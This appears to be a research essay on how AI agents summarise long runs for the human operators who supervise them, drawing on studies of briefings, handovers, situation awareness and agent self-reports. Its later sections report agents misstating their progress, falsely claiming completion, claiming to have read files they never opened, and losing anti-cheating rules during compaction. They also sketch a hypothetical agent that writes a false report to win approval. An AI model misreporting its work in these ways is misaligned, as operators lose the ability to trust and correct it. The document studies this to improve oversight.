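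Five experts tried the system on seven pieces of research in AI, neuroscience and biology. They rated its usability at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for working from the raw dialogue, logs and code. The second figure is doubtful because one of the seven ratings behind it is 0.8, on a scale that starts at 1. Each rating also equals the corresponding rating for the system's graph multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so the experts may have scored the raw material as a fraction of the graph's score instead of rating it separately.

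The experts judged 98% of the nodes and 96% of the links correct, but an accurate graph was not always easy to follow. One graph had all 23 nodes right and still got 2 out of 5 for interpretability. Another graph with 21 nodes got 5, so size alone doesn't explain the low score. When the agent began a new line of work late in a run, the second model sometimes wrongly attached it to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence. An operator who found a mistake in the first experiment might then discard the second unnecessarily.

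*AgentTrails* (2026) builds a similar graph from a finished log. In its worked example, the graph of a physics calculation shows which results fed into which others, even though the related steps were scattered across the log. The paper presents this example as a usage scenario, not as a test with readers.

People may like a picture of an agent's process without getting better at finding mistakes in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions.

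| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart did worst. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a chart of sensible steps doesn't show that the agent carried one of them out badly. The checklist took longest, partly because some readers went back to the full trace to see how its items fitted together. The comparison is rough because each design had its own tasks and only two wrong answers, but the flowchart result is consistent with the experience of the researcher who checked the plan and missed the error in its execution.

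A graph is most useful to an operator for tracing what a known mistake has affected. It is a poor substitute for a list of what the work had to achieve and whether it did.

### What to put first

These studies suggest several features of a good briefing, but none tested all of them together. Each feature also takes up space or brings some risk.

The goal can serve as the heading. Hossain and colleagues quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that readers compare the action with what they asked for rather than with their memory of it. In the migration, the line "You asked for all two million customers" would make 14,000 missing ones hard to overlook. Rereading the request also gives operators a chance to notice that they now want something else. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several people changed their request after seeing partial results, for example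 by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. However, long instructions won't fit in a heading, so somebody has to choose which ones to quote. Operators are also likely to stop reading a line that is the same in every report.

The briefing should next list any decision that the operator has to make, with its deadline and what the agent will do if nobody replies, so that an operator who reads only three lines sees what can't wait. The operator may then answer the question and ignore the rest. The agent's choice of options can also steer the answer. One of the researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. Perhaps the recommendations were good, but a list of options also discourages people from thinking of others. Some participants in the browsing study wanted to propose an alternative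 when the software only let them accept or reject, so a briefing should let operators do that.

Changes should come before background, because the operator has already read and approved the background. Three people in the browsing study asked for a clearer account of how a revised plan differed from the previous one. But an operator who supervises six agents may not remember what any of them was doing on Friday, so a few lines of background should follow.

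### Alternatives, gaps and evidence

If a briefing describes only the path the agent took, the operator tends to ask whether that path is sensible and may not ask whether another would have been better. One participant in the browsing study complained that citations "force us to go on the same path" as the agent. Participants liked the list of assumptions partly because it showed what else the agent could have done. But the average run in the Atlas study had 28 deferred or rejected options, which would fill more than a page at 20 words each, so a briefing has to omit most of them.

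A briefing also needs to include the agent's reason for choosing or rejecting each alternative. Two people in the week-long trial of Atlas wanted to know why the agent had preferred one branch to another, but the record showed only which branch it had chosen. An entry such as "Rejected placeholder addresses because messages would bounce" lets the operator disagree with the reason.

A briefing should also state what the agent looked for and failed to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use the browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for young visitors and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. If the agent had reported "I could not find the youth price, so I assumed $25" (the figure is invented),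 they would have known what to check. Similarly, the program behind Hossain and colleagues' screen can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation", so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for safety. Too many such warnings would hide the important ones, so the agent should leave out doubts that couldn't affect the result.

Links let the operator check a claim without searching the trace. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a paper on managing an agent's memory, points out that prose summaries erase the record of where each statement came from, so the harness has to preserve the links deliberately. However, evidence reassures people whether or not they examine it. Some participants in the browsing study accepted wrong answers because the summary displayed supporting evidence, and several didn't open all the screenshots attached to a claim. A link should lead to the specific line or message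 that confirms or refutes the claim, since a link to a 40-page file is hardly better than no link.

### Brief visits and a stable layout

Participants in the browsing study wanted an overview from which they could open the details. This keeps the first page short and suits operators who need different amounts of detail, but most readers will see only what the writer of the overview chooses to include. Most of the people who used Atlas for a week stayed in the chat window and did not discover the other views on their own. Anything that could change the operator's decision therefore belongs on the first page, though its explanation can be one click away.

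In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider people who return to a task for only a few seconds at a time. They argue that the task should keep running when its window is closed, that a returning user should be able to understand its state without rereading the history, and that the interface should show what the user can do next. If the software can't determine the current state, the screen should show that.

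The Orvlet prototype reduces each task to a small label at the edge of the screen that shows the task's status and one main control. The label fades after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more detail. The controls keep their place and meaning as the task changes. For example, if a user switches from quiet background music to instrumental jazz, the pause button stays where it was. If a control stops working, the card should show this rather than silently give the button another function.

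*Calm Agent* is a position paper and reports no user test. Its examples are small: playing music, showing two time zones, counting the stars on a software project and comparing two share prices. A wrong share price is easy to correct, and none of these tasks involves a promise to a supplier. Jin and colleagues recognise that a compact display showing only the most common controls may hide a rare but necessary decision. Making rare decisions is a large part of an operator's job when supervising a long-running agent.

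The argument for stability still seems sound for longer reports. If commitments always appear in the same place, an operator can check them in seconds and will notice when the list has grown. A fixed form should keep a heading even when there is nothing under it, because the operator can later check "Commitments: none" against the record, while a missing heading is ambiguous. But people tend to read familiar forms less carefully. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people accepted consent requests with little thought when the requests resembled ones they had seen before. An unusual problem may also fit none of the headings, so the form needs a space for problems its designer did not foresee.

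### What a summary can leave out

However well somebody arranges a page, it can hold only a small part of a long run. *KVMem* (2026), another paper on agents' memory, explains why some loss is unavoidable. If H is the history of a run and C(H) its summary, a summary shorter than the history must allow cases in which

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Two different runs then produce the same summary, and a reader can't tell which one happened. The poor summary of the migration has this defect. Its claim that "All records now pass validation after a minor fix to the copy script" would be equally true if the agent had corrected a date format without losing anyone's record.

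An operator needs only enough of the agent's history to respond to it correctly. A summary can therefore omit a detail if the operator should respond the same way to every history that fits the remaining text. It can usually leave out exact commands, temporary files and failed attempts with no lasting effect. It should include the number of samples in an experiment, because a researcher would accept a result from 2,000 samples but probably rerun one from 20.

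In practice nobody knows for certain what the operator would do, so the choice depends on likelihood and cost. Let q be the chance that a detail changes the operator's decision, L the time that the better decision saves, and t the time the detail takes to read. The detail is worth including if

qL > t

Suppose a line about the sample size takes five seconds to read and rerunning the experiment later would waste five hours. The line is worth reading even if the chance that the operator would object is only one in 3,600. Hundreds of details might pass such a low threshold, so the writer still has to rank them by qL/t and stop at the end of the page. The time lost (L) and the reading time (t) are fairly easy to estimate. The chance of an objection (q) is harder to estimate because it depends on what the operator knows and cares about.

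*KVMem* adds that no compressed version is guaranteed to keep everything a later step will need unless its writer knows what will matter. Summaries for operators have the same limit. An operator may not need to know on Saturday which customers have no email address, but will need to know on Monday if somebody mentions that phone customers are the most profitable. The full trace must therefore be kept after the summary is written, so that the operator can check it when a doubt arises.

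A summary can also keep a fact but compress it too much. In the study of approval screens, some forbidden requests depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 of these requests whether they saw the sentence about the combined effect or the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and propose a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation. The groups are tiny, but the suggestion is plausible. For example, "The agent accepted a switchover on Monday" is alarming only if the reader also knows that nobody has rehearsed the switchover and that cancelling becomes expensive at noon.

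### Who decides what is important

The agent usually decides what goes into a briefing, because it writes the summary. According to *Beyond Compaction*, what stays in depends on the model's judgement at the time of writing, which may not match what somebody will need later. For example, an agent that sets a sample limit of 20 and considers it unimportant will have no reason to mention it in a briefing.

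Evidence from the notes that agents write for themselves suggests that summaries are most likely to lose instructions about how to work and what not to do. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had compacted the text. The summaries kept about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given beforehand, but they dropped these instructions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the files it has already made, but it can't recover a rule like "don't touch the billing folder", because obeying the rule leaves no trace in those files.

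The paper also tested whether summaries preserved three rules against cheating on a programming benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules at each compaction and lost all three 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 and never lost all three. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule does not come back unless somebody repeats it. These summaries were for the agent's own use. A briefing for a person might keep more of the rules, but the same model would write it from the same shortened text.

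*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal agents, proposes that compaction summaries keep the constraints still in force, the decisions still open and the state of finished tasks, and discard the exploration that led there. This would protect the instructions that agents tend to lose. But it discards too much for an operator, because the exploration includes the rejected options that people in the Atlas study found so useful.

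It is better for the agent to choose only part of what goes into a report. Before the run, the operator can list what every report must contain, such as prohibitions, spending, messages to outsiders and any quantity set in the instructions. The harness can copy the prohibitions word for word and take the figures from its own records. The agent then chooses what else to include, and a monitor can suggest items the agent missed, though the monitors in Sun and colleagues' tests often picked the wrong decision.

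The operator's list will have gaps too. The researcher who expected 2,000 samples would probably not have thought to require every report to state the sample size. After finding the limit of 20, they could add sample size to the list for the next run.

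## Whether better briefings make better supervisors

A better briefing could help an operator feel better informed, answer questions about the run more easily, or catch more of the agent's errors. A briefing can achieve some of these outcomes without the others, though researchers often treat them as one. Someone who reads the poor summary of the record migration may feel fully informed and can correctly say that the switchover is on Monday at 22:00, but still doesn't know that 14,000 customers are missing.

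Catching errors matters most to the work, but the other outcomes are easier to measure. For example, the favourable results for Atlas are people's ratings of their own understanding.

### Freezing a task to question the operator

People can't rate their knowledge of things they haven't noticed, so asking them how well they understand a situation mostly measures their confidence. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is more objective. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and questions the operator about it. A pilot might have to say how high the aircraft is, whether it has enough fuel and where the nearest traffic will be in a minute. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people who answer after a task is over forget details, reconstruct them and generalise too much. Freezing the task avoids this, and the random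 timing stops operators from preparing.

In two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley found that the interruptions did not disturb normal performance. Her review of 243 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), put SAGAT's sensitivity to differences in awareness at 94%, compared with 73% for questions asked while the task continues and 64% for SPAM, a rival method that leaves the display visible and times the answers. Endsley invented SAGAT, so she was evaluating her own method. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, also object that her review scored earlier results by their statistical significance, which exaggerates the link between awareness and performance. A separate analysis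 of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate link. Operators who answer well will therefore tend to perform better, but their answers can't replace a count of the errors they catch.

Researchers could test an agent's briefing in the same way. They would replay a finished run, stop it at a checkpoint and give each operator one of two briefings, chosen at random. After reading it, the operator would close it and answer questions at each of Endsley's levels. For the migration, the questions might be these:

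| Question | Answer from the trace | Answer from the poor summary |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the two million customers are in the new database? | 1,986,000 | All of them |
| Is the company ready to return to the old database if the new system fails? | Nobody knows, because the rehearsal never took place | None |
| What will it cost to cancel on Monday afternoon? | £6,000 | None |

An operator who answers "all of them" after reading the poor summary has understood it, but the answer is wrong. The same answer from an operator who read the better summary would be a misreading. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to score each answer against both the trace and the summary the operator read. If they scored it only against the summary, a clear but false summary would get full marks.

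The questions can also prompt concerns the operator didn't already have, such as a worry about returning to the old database. The test should therefore begin by asking what the operator would tell the agent to do next, and record whether the operator mentions the missing customers unprompted. Closing the briefing makes the test a little harsh, since a real operator could reread it, but an operator who takes a call from the supplier an hour later may have to rely on memory.

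### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have directly tested whether people supervise a machine better when it shows them more about itself. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model as a guide to what such a machine should display. Its three levels roughly match Endsley's. The lowest level shows the agent's goal and current actions, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds what it expects to happen. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the highest level includes the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast. A state summary with beliefs, plans and reasons contains much of the same information.

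*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model. Participants directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles through a computer, and for every mission an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same person's performance across levels. An operator who takes the preferred plan when the alternative is better has missed an error by the agent, so performance in this design is a much closer measure of catching errors than a rating is.

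*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers two interfaces, one for managing vehicles and one for soldiers working with a ground robot. As transparency increased, human-agent teams performed better and people's trust became more appropriate. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) adds that greater transparency need not increase the operator's workload. Including uncertainty in the display did not raise trust any further.

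*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) also tested a vehicle interface. Showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, but operators performed better. A designer who relied on users' opinions might have removed the feature that helped them.

A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. Higher levels also contained more information, so the experiments show the value of adding reasons and forecasts more than the value of arranging them well. The researchers also designed the displays, so the agent filled in fields they had chosen and could not leave out any that seemed unimportant.

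### Structured handovers in hospitals

A doctor who starts a shift is in much the same position as an operator returning to a long run, and has to take over patients whose treatment somebody else has been managing. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) tested a standard form for this handover, called I-PASS. The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* lists its parts:

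- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans
- Synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard

Nine programmes that train children's doctors in the United States and Canada introduced the I-PASS handover method between 2011 and 2013. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, according to Critical Care Alert's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015). Physician's Weekly reports that handovers more often included every key element but took no longer. The study is valuable because it counted errors in real work, which few studies of briefings do.

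The I-PASS study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, but had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers. The researchers therefore could not separate the effect of I-PASS from other improvements over the same period. Errors fell at most of the sites, so a coincidence at one hospital is an unlikely explanation, but a wider trend could have affected them all.

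Along with the form, Starmer and colleagues introduced training for doctors, observation of handovers by senior staff, and a campaign encouraging everyone to keep going. *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs* reports that the share of trainee doctors who said they had received handover training rose from 60.3% to 98.9%. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, attributes the improvement to a very high level of engagement among the doctors. If errors fell because doctors began to take handovers seriously, an agent that fills in the same headings for a distracted operator may achieve very little.

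The receiver's restatement could be worth copying for agents. It works like a small SAGAT test during ordinary work. An operator might write, "You have booked Monday night, and I can cancel for free until noon," and the harness could compare this with its record of the booking. This would catch a misreading, but if the briefing were false and there were no accurate record elsewhere, the operator would repeat the false claim and the check would miss it.

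### When explanations raise trust without raising accuracy

Before agents became common, researchers had found that explaining a machine's output can make people trust it for poor reasons. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reviews some of this work. In one study, explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. In another, people who checked facts with a language model relied on it too much when it gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but not consistently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Most of this research concerned single recommendations from older systems, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't show how operators will treat an agent's report.

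He et al. tested whether taking part in an agent's work would make people's trust in it more accurate. They had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date, for six simulated tasks such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws.

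Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Between 75% and 97% of each group had calibrated trust on the sound plans, but only 3% to 27% did on the flawed ones. The average was about 50% in all four groups, so taking part made no difference. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

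This measure can count trust as misplaced even when the agent gets the task right. The plan for repaying a credit card counted as flawed, but the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust. It put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them, and the plan never produced a correct result unless it was edited. In the two groups that could not edit it, 89% and 80% of people trusted it.

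Editing plans had mixed effects. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But when people edited the sound plan for setting an alarm and the agent then worked alone, success fell from 95% to 75%. Correcting individual actions helped most on a travel task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23%, but most of the errors remained. Participants who could intervene also reported a heavier workload and less confidence in the agent, though being less confident doesn't necessarily make an operator better at telling an agent's good plans from its bad ones.

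### Errors caught by people supervising agents

After comparing their three kinds of summary, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new interface. It listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, followed by the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from a web-browsing agent, using the new interface for four and the standard trace for the other four. Half of the answers were wrong.

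Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the standard trace. The published averages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind those percentages:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

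The new interface did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two correct answers that had been rejected with the standard trace. People who caught an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed one were more confident that nothing was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this confidence, because the interface ticked any requirement that the agent claimed to have met, whether or not it had.

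With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and the uncertainty range for the rise in misplaced confidence almost includes zero. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. In ordinary use, most operators would not repeat an agent's work, so they would depend more on the interface and might catch fewer errors with either one.

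*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how people miss errors. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

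Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 they missed. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they didn't, so confidence hardly distinguished success from failure. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones.

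Few participants were simply lazy. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each of the 71 cases through the steps that lead to a repair:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
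| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect by other routes. The largest drop in numbers was between participants who checked something and those who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its code would reveal this. Testing a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of this kind but did not see what it meant.

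This suggests that a briefing should list the requirements nobody has tested. For example, an operator who reads "No check covers refunds" can try a refund next, but "All checks pass" would not reveal that gap. Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but did not test it.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference is only suggestive. If the difference holds up, a few uneventful reports could be enough to make an operator less alert, and most reports from a good agent will be uneventful.

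*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, they must supervise agents during the work. The experiment on silent defects supports the premise but gives little reason to accept the conclusion. Its participants were present throughout, could question the agent at any time and had only one short function to examine, but they still missed most of the defects because they didn't ask the right question.

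Researchers plant the errors in laboratory studies, so it is useful to compare those studies with real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analyses three experiments in which a person supervised a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors. Agents corrected many of the remaining errors, whether their own or another agent's. The percentages are based on recorded corrections, so they exclude errors that nobody found.

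Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person tended to check whether the results made physical sense. A briefing for such a supervisor might help more by showing the measurements than by explaining the code. The person made mistakes too, including misreading the system's status, which a clearer briefing should make less likely.

### How far the older results carry over

Research on vehicles and hospitals gives good reason to include plans, forecasts and contingencies in a briefing, and to have the reader confirm what they have understood. People taking over someone else's work need these things whether the work is flying, medicine or software. The reported improvements in performance are much less likely to carry over to supervising AI agents.

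An agent's report on its own work is not an independent check, because the same judgement shapes both the work and the report. An aircraft's altimeter, by contrast, measures height regardless of what the pilot or autopilot believes. The agent's prose gives little warning of a mistake, because a language model writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Doctors can also give mistaken handovers, but the incoming doctor can examine the patient, who often shows signs that the handover was wrong, whereas a missing database record gives no sign until somebody looks for it.

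Pilots and doctors have years of training in what normal looks like, while operators of agents may be supervising work they couldn't do themselves. A briefing can give operators facts about the run, but it can't easily give them the experience to recognize which facts are suspicious. In the experiment on silent defects, people who called themselves advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, and beginners resolved 17%. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the difference is in the expected direction.

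The experiments on agents probably overstate how well operators catch errors. In the browsing study half of the answers were wrong, and in the coding study two tasks in three began with faulty code. People who expect errors look for them, but an operator who has read 30 accurate reports in a row has less reason to examine the next one.

This evidence only partly supports the premise that the operator will understand the summary. A good briefing can help people find facts faster and answer questions about a run. The evidence that it helps them catch errors is promising for vehicle operators and hospital doctors, but so far weak for people who supervise language-model agents. Those supervisors did catch errors readily when separate evidence, such as a failed check, contradicted the agent's account. Figures that the harness adds to a briefing from its own records can contradict the agent's account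 in the same way.

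## How accurately agents report their own work

The more often an agent's own account is wrong, the more an operator needs separate evidence. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done, and their results often show that a summary can't be assumed to be true.

### Four ways a report can fail

A report can be false, incomplete, overconfident or insincere, and a single sentence can fail in more than one of these ways.

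A report is false if it contradicts what happened, for example if the migration agent writes that all two million customers are in the new database when 14,000 are missing.

A report is incomplete if it omits something the operator needs, even if every sentence is true. "The new database holds 1,986,000 records, and they pass validation" may be true, but an operator who reads only that will not learn that the rehearsal never took place.

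A report is overconfident if it expresses more certainty than the evidence supports. For example, an agent might write that the company can switch back to the old database within an hour, when nobody has rehearsed the switch. The claim may turn out to be right, but the agent has no grounds for it.

A report is insincere if the agent asserts something it does not believe. If an agent wrongly believes that a copy failed but reports that it succeeded, the report is insincere even though it is true.

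A false report does not by itself show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Suppose the migration agent reports that it has rehearsed the return to the old database, when in fact it tried and found no free server. It could have come to write this in several ways:

- Compaction shortened the record of the failed attempt to "rollback rehearsal done", and the agent relied on the shortened text.
- A subagent (a second agent that does part of the work for the first) reported that the rehearsal was complete, and the main agent repeated this without checking.
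- The agent misread the output of a test program.
- The accepted plan included a rehearsal, and the model wrote the kind of report that usually follows such a plan without consulting the record.
- The agent had the failure in its context and wrote the opposite so that the operator would let the switchover go ahead.

Only the last of these is deception, but the operator would read the same sentence in every case. To tell them apart, somebody has to find out what information the agent had when it wrote the report and whether it would have written something different with nothing to gain.

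*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts an agent as overclaiming if its final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition does not depend on the quality of the work or require intent, so researchers can measure false reports without settling whether the agent meant to deceive.

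### Reporting progress in the middle of a task

At most checkpoints the work is unfinished, and the operator needs to know how far it has got. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can report this correctly. They used τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer, for example one whose mobile internet is slow. They added one instruction. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag that named the current stage of the task:

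- The agent is still gathering information.
- The agent is ready to act but has changed nothing yet.
- Something has changed, but the task is not finished.
- The task is finished.

The researchers determined the true stage without relying on the agent. For each message, a program replayed the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checked what had changed. If nothing had changed, the agent had not yet acted. If something had changed, the task was finished if it met the benchmark's conditions for success and under way if it did not. The program determined the stage before anyone looked at the agent's tag. It could not distinguish an agent that was gathering information from one that was ready to act, so it accepted either tag until the first change.

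Even a mechanical answer key needs checking. Twenty of the telecom tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a human. An early version of the scoring rule left out this requirement and counted those tasks as finished from the first message, until an audit found the mistake.

The table shows how often five of the models gave the correct tag in the telecom tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
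|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (formatting removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (formatting removed) | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were reliable at the start and the end but almost always wrong in between. Both got worse as the middle stage went on, with GPT-5.5 falling from 22% correct in the first fifth of that stage to 7% in the last. Four other models mostly ignored the instruction to include a tag, doing so in at most 10% of their messages.

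GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so the strict version of the scoring program found no valid tag and gave it zero throughout. After removing the wrapper, Wang and colleagues found that the model had named the correct stage at all 726 mid-task messages, but at only 65 of 135 messages after completion.

That last result partly reflects a disagreement about what "finished" means. Eighteen of the 135 messages came after Astra had handed the customer to a human, and another 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved. Astra did not claim completion at any of those 60 messages. At the other 75, it was right 65 times. A careful human agent might also wait for the customer to confirm, so this weakness seems less serious than the low score suggests.

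The mid-task errors matter more to an operator. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already left, and the rest indicated completion too early. Most of these reports understated what the agent had done, which can be as harmful as overstating it. An operator who reads that the agent has changed nothing yet may think they can still cancel without having anything to undo.

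A model can also complete a task but report its progress inaccurately. GPT-5.5 completed one task although both of its mid-task reports named an earlier stage than the one it had reached. In a version of the test without a customer, a GPT model instead declared that it was done before it had met the task's requirements. The software then ended the run with the connection speed at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

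### Scripted conversations and failed remedies

In natural conversations, agents choose when to send a message, so researchers cannot control where reports appear. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The researchers wrote the earlier turns, including the agent's, and stopped the script at fixed points where the model had to give the next reply. A report was due at four of these points. The model could fail by omitting the report, calling the next tool instead of reporting, getting the format wrong or naming the wrong stage.

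The main test included seven models. The table shows the share of correct reports for the three with the smallest, median and largest gaps between the last point and the earlier ones.

| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

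Here the models mostly failed by omitting the report or by carrying on with the work. They reported the wrong stage much less often than in τ²-bench. An operator who relied on the agent to decide when to report would often have received nothing while the work was under way.

Wang and colleagues then tried several simple remedies. Telling the model the true stage in the prompt hardly helped: even on an optimistic reading of the statistics, it closed no more than a sixth of the gap in the six models with a clear gap. Replacing the changing tag with a fixed word lowered the scores of four models. A reminder at the end of the conversation cut missing reports from 25% to 17% at the two points where the model could act, but in about half of the replies at those points, the model still called a tool when it should have reported. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning changed mid-task scores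 by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

The largest change in the models' reports came from an experiment that kept the amount of completed work the same. After the first of two steps was done, the researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a field assigning that step to another system. The share of responses that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. This figure reflects both changes combined. In a follow-up with eight models, the researchers tested the changes separately, and each increased false completion claims.

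A model may have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do. That reading is understandable, but it could easily mislead an operator. For example, if the migration agent loses access to the test server and the supplier's engineers agree to run the rehearsal, the agent may report that the migration is complete before anyone has run the rehearsal.

### Files that agents claimed to have read

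Smyth and colleagues tested the accuracy of agents' final reports with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a folder of files. One task is to write a planning brief based on a software team's backlog, and another is to check mathematical proofs. The other three concern code: a security audit, an infrastructure review, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The researchers prompted the agent to describe how it had scoped its review and gave it no reason to hide anything.

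Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers used the trace to determine which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent or a subagent had received even one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of unread files.

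| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That it had reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| That the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

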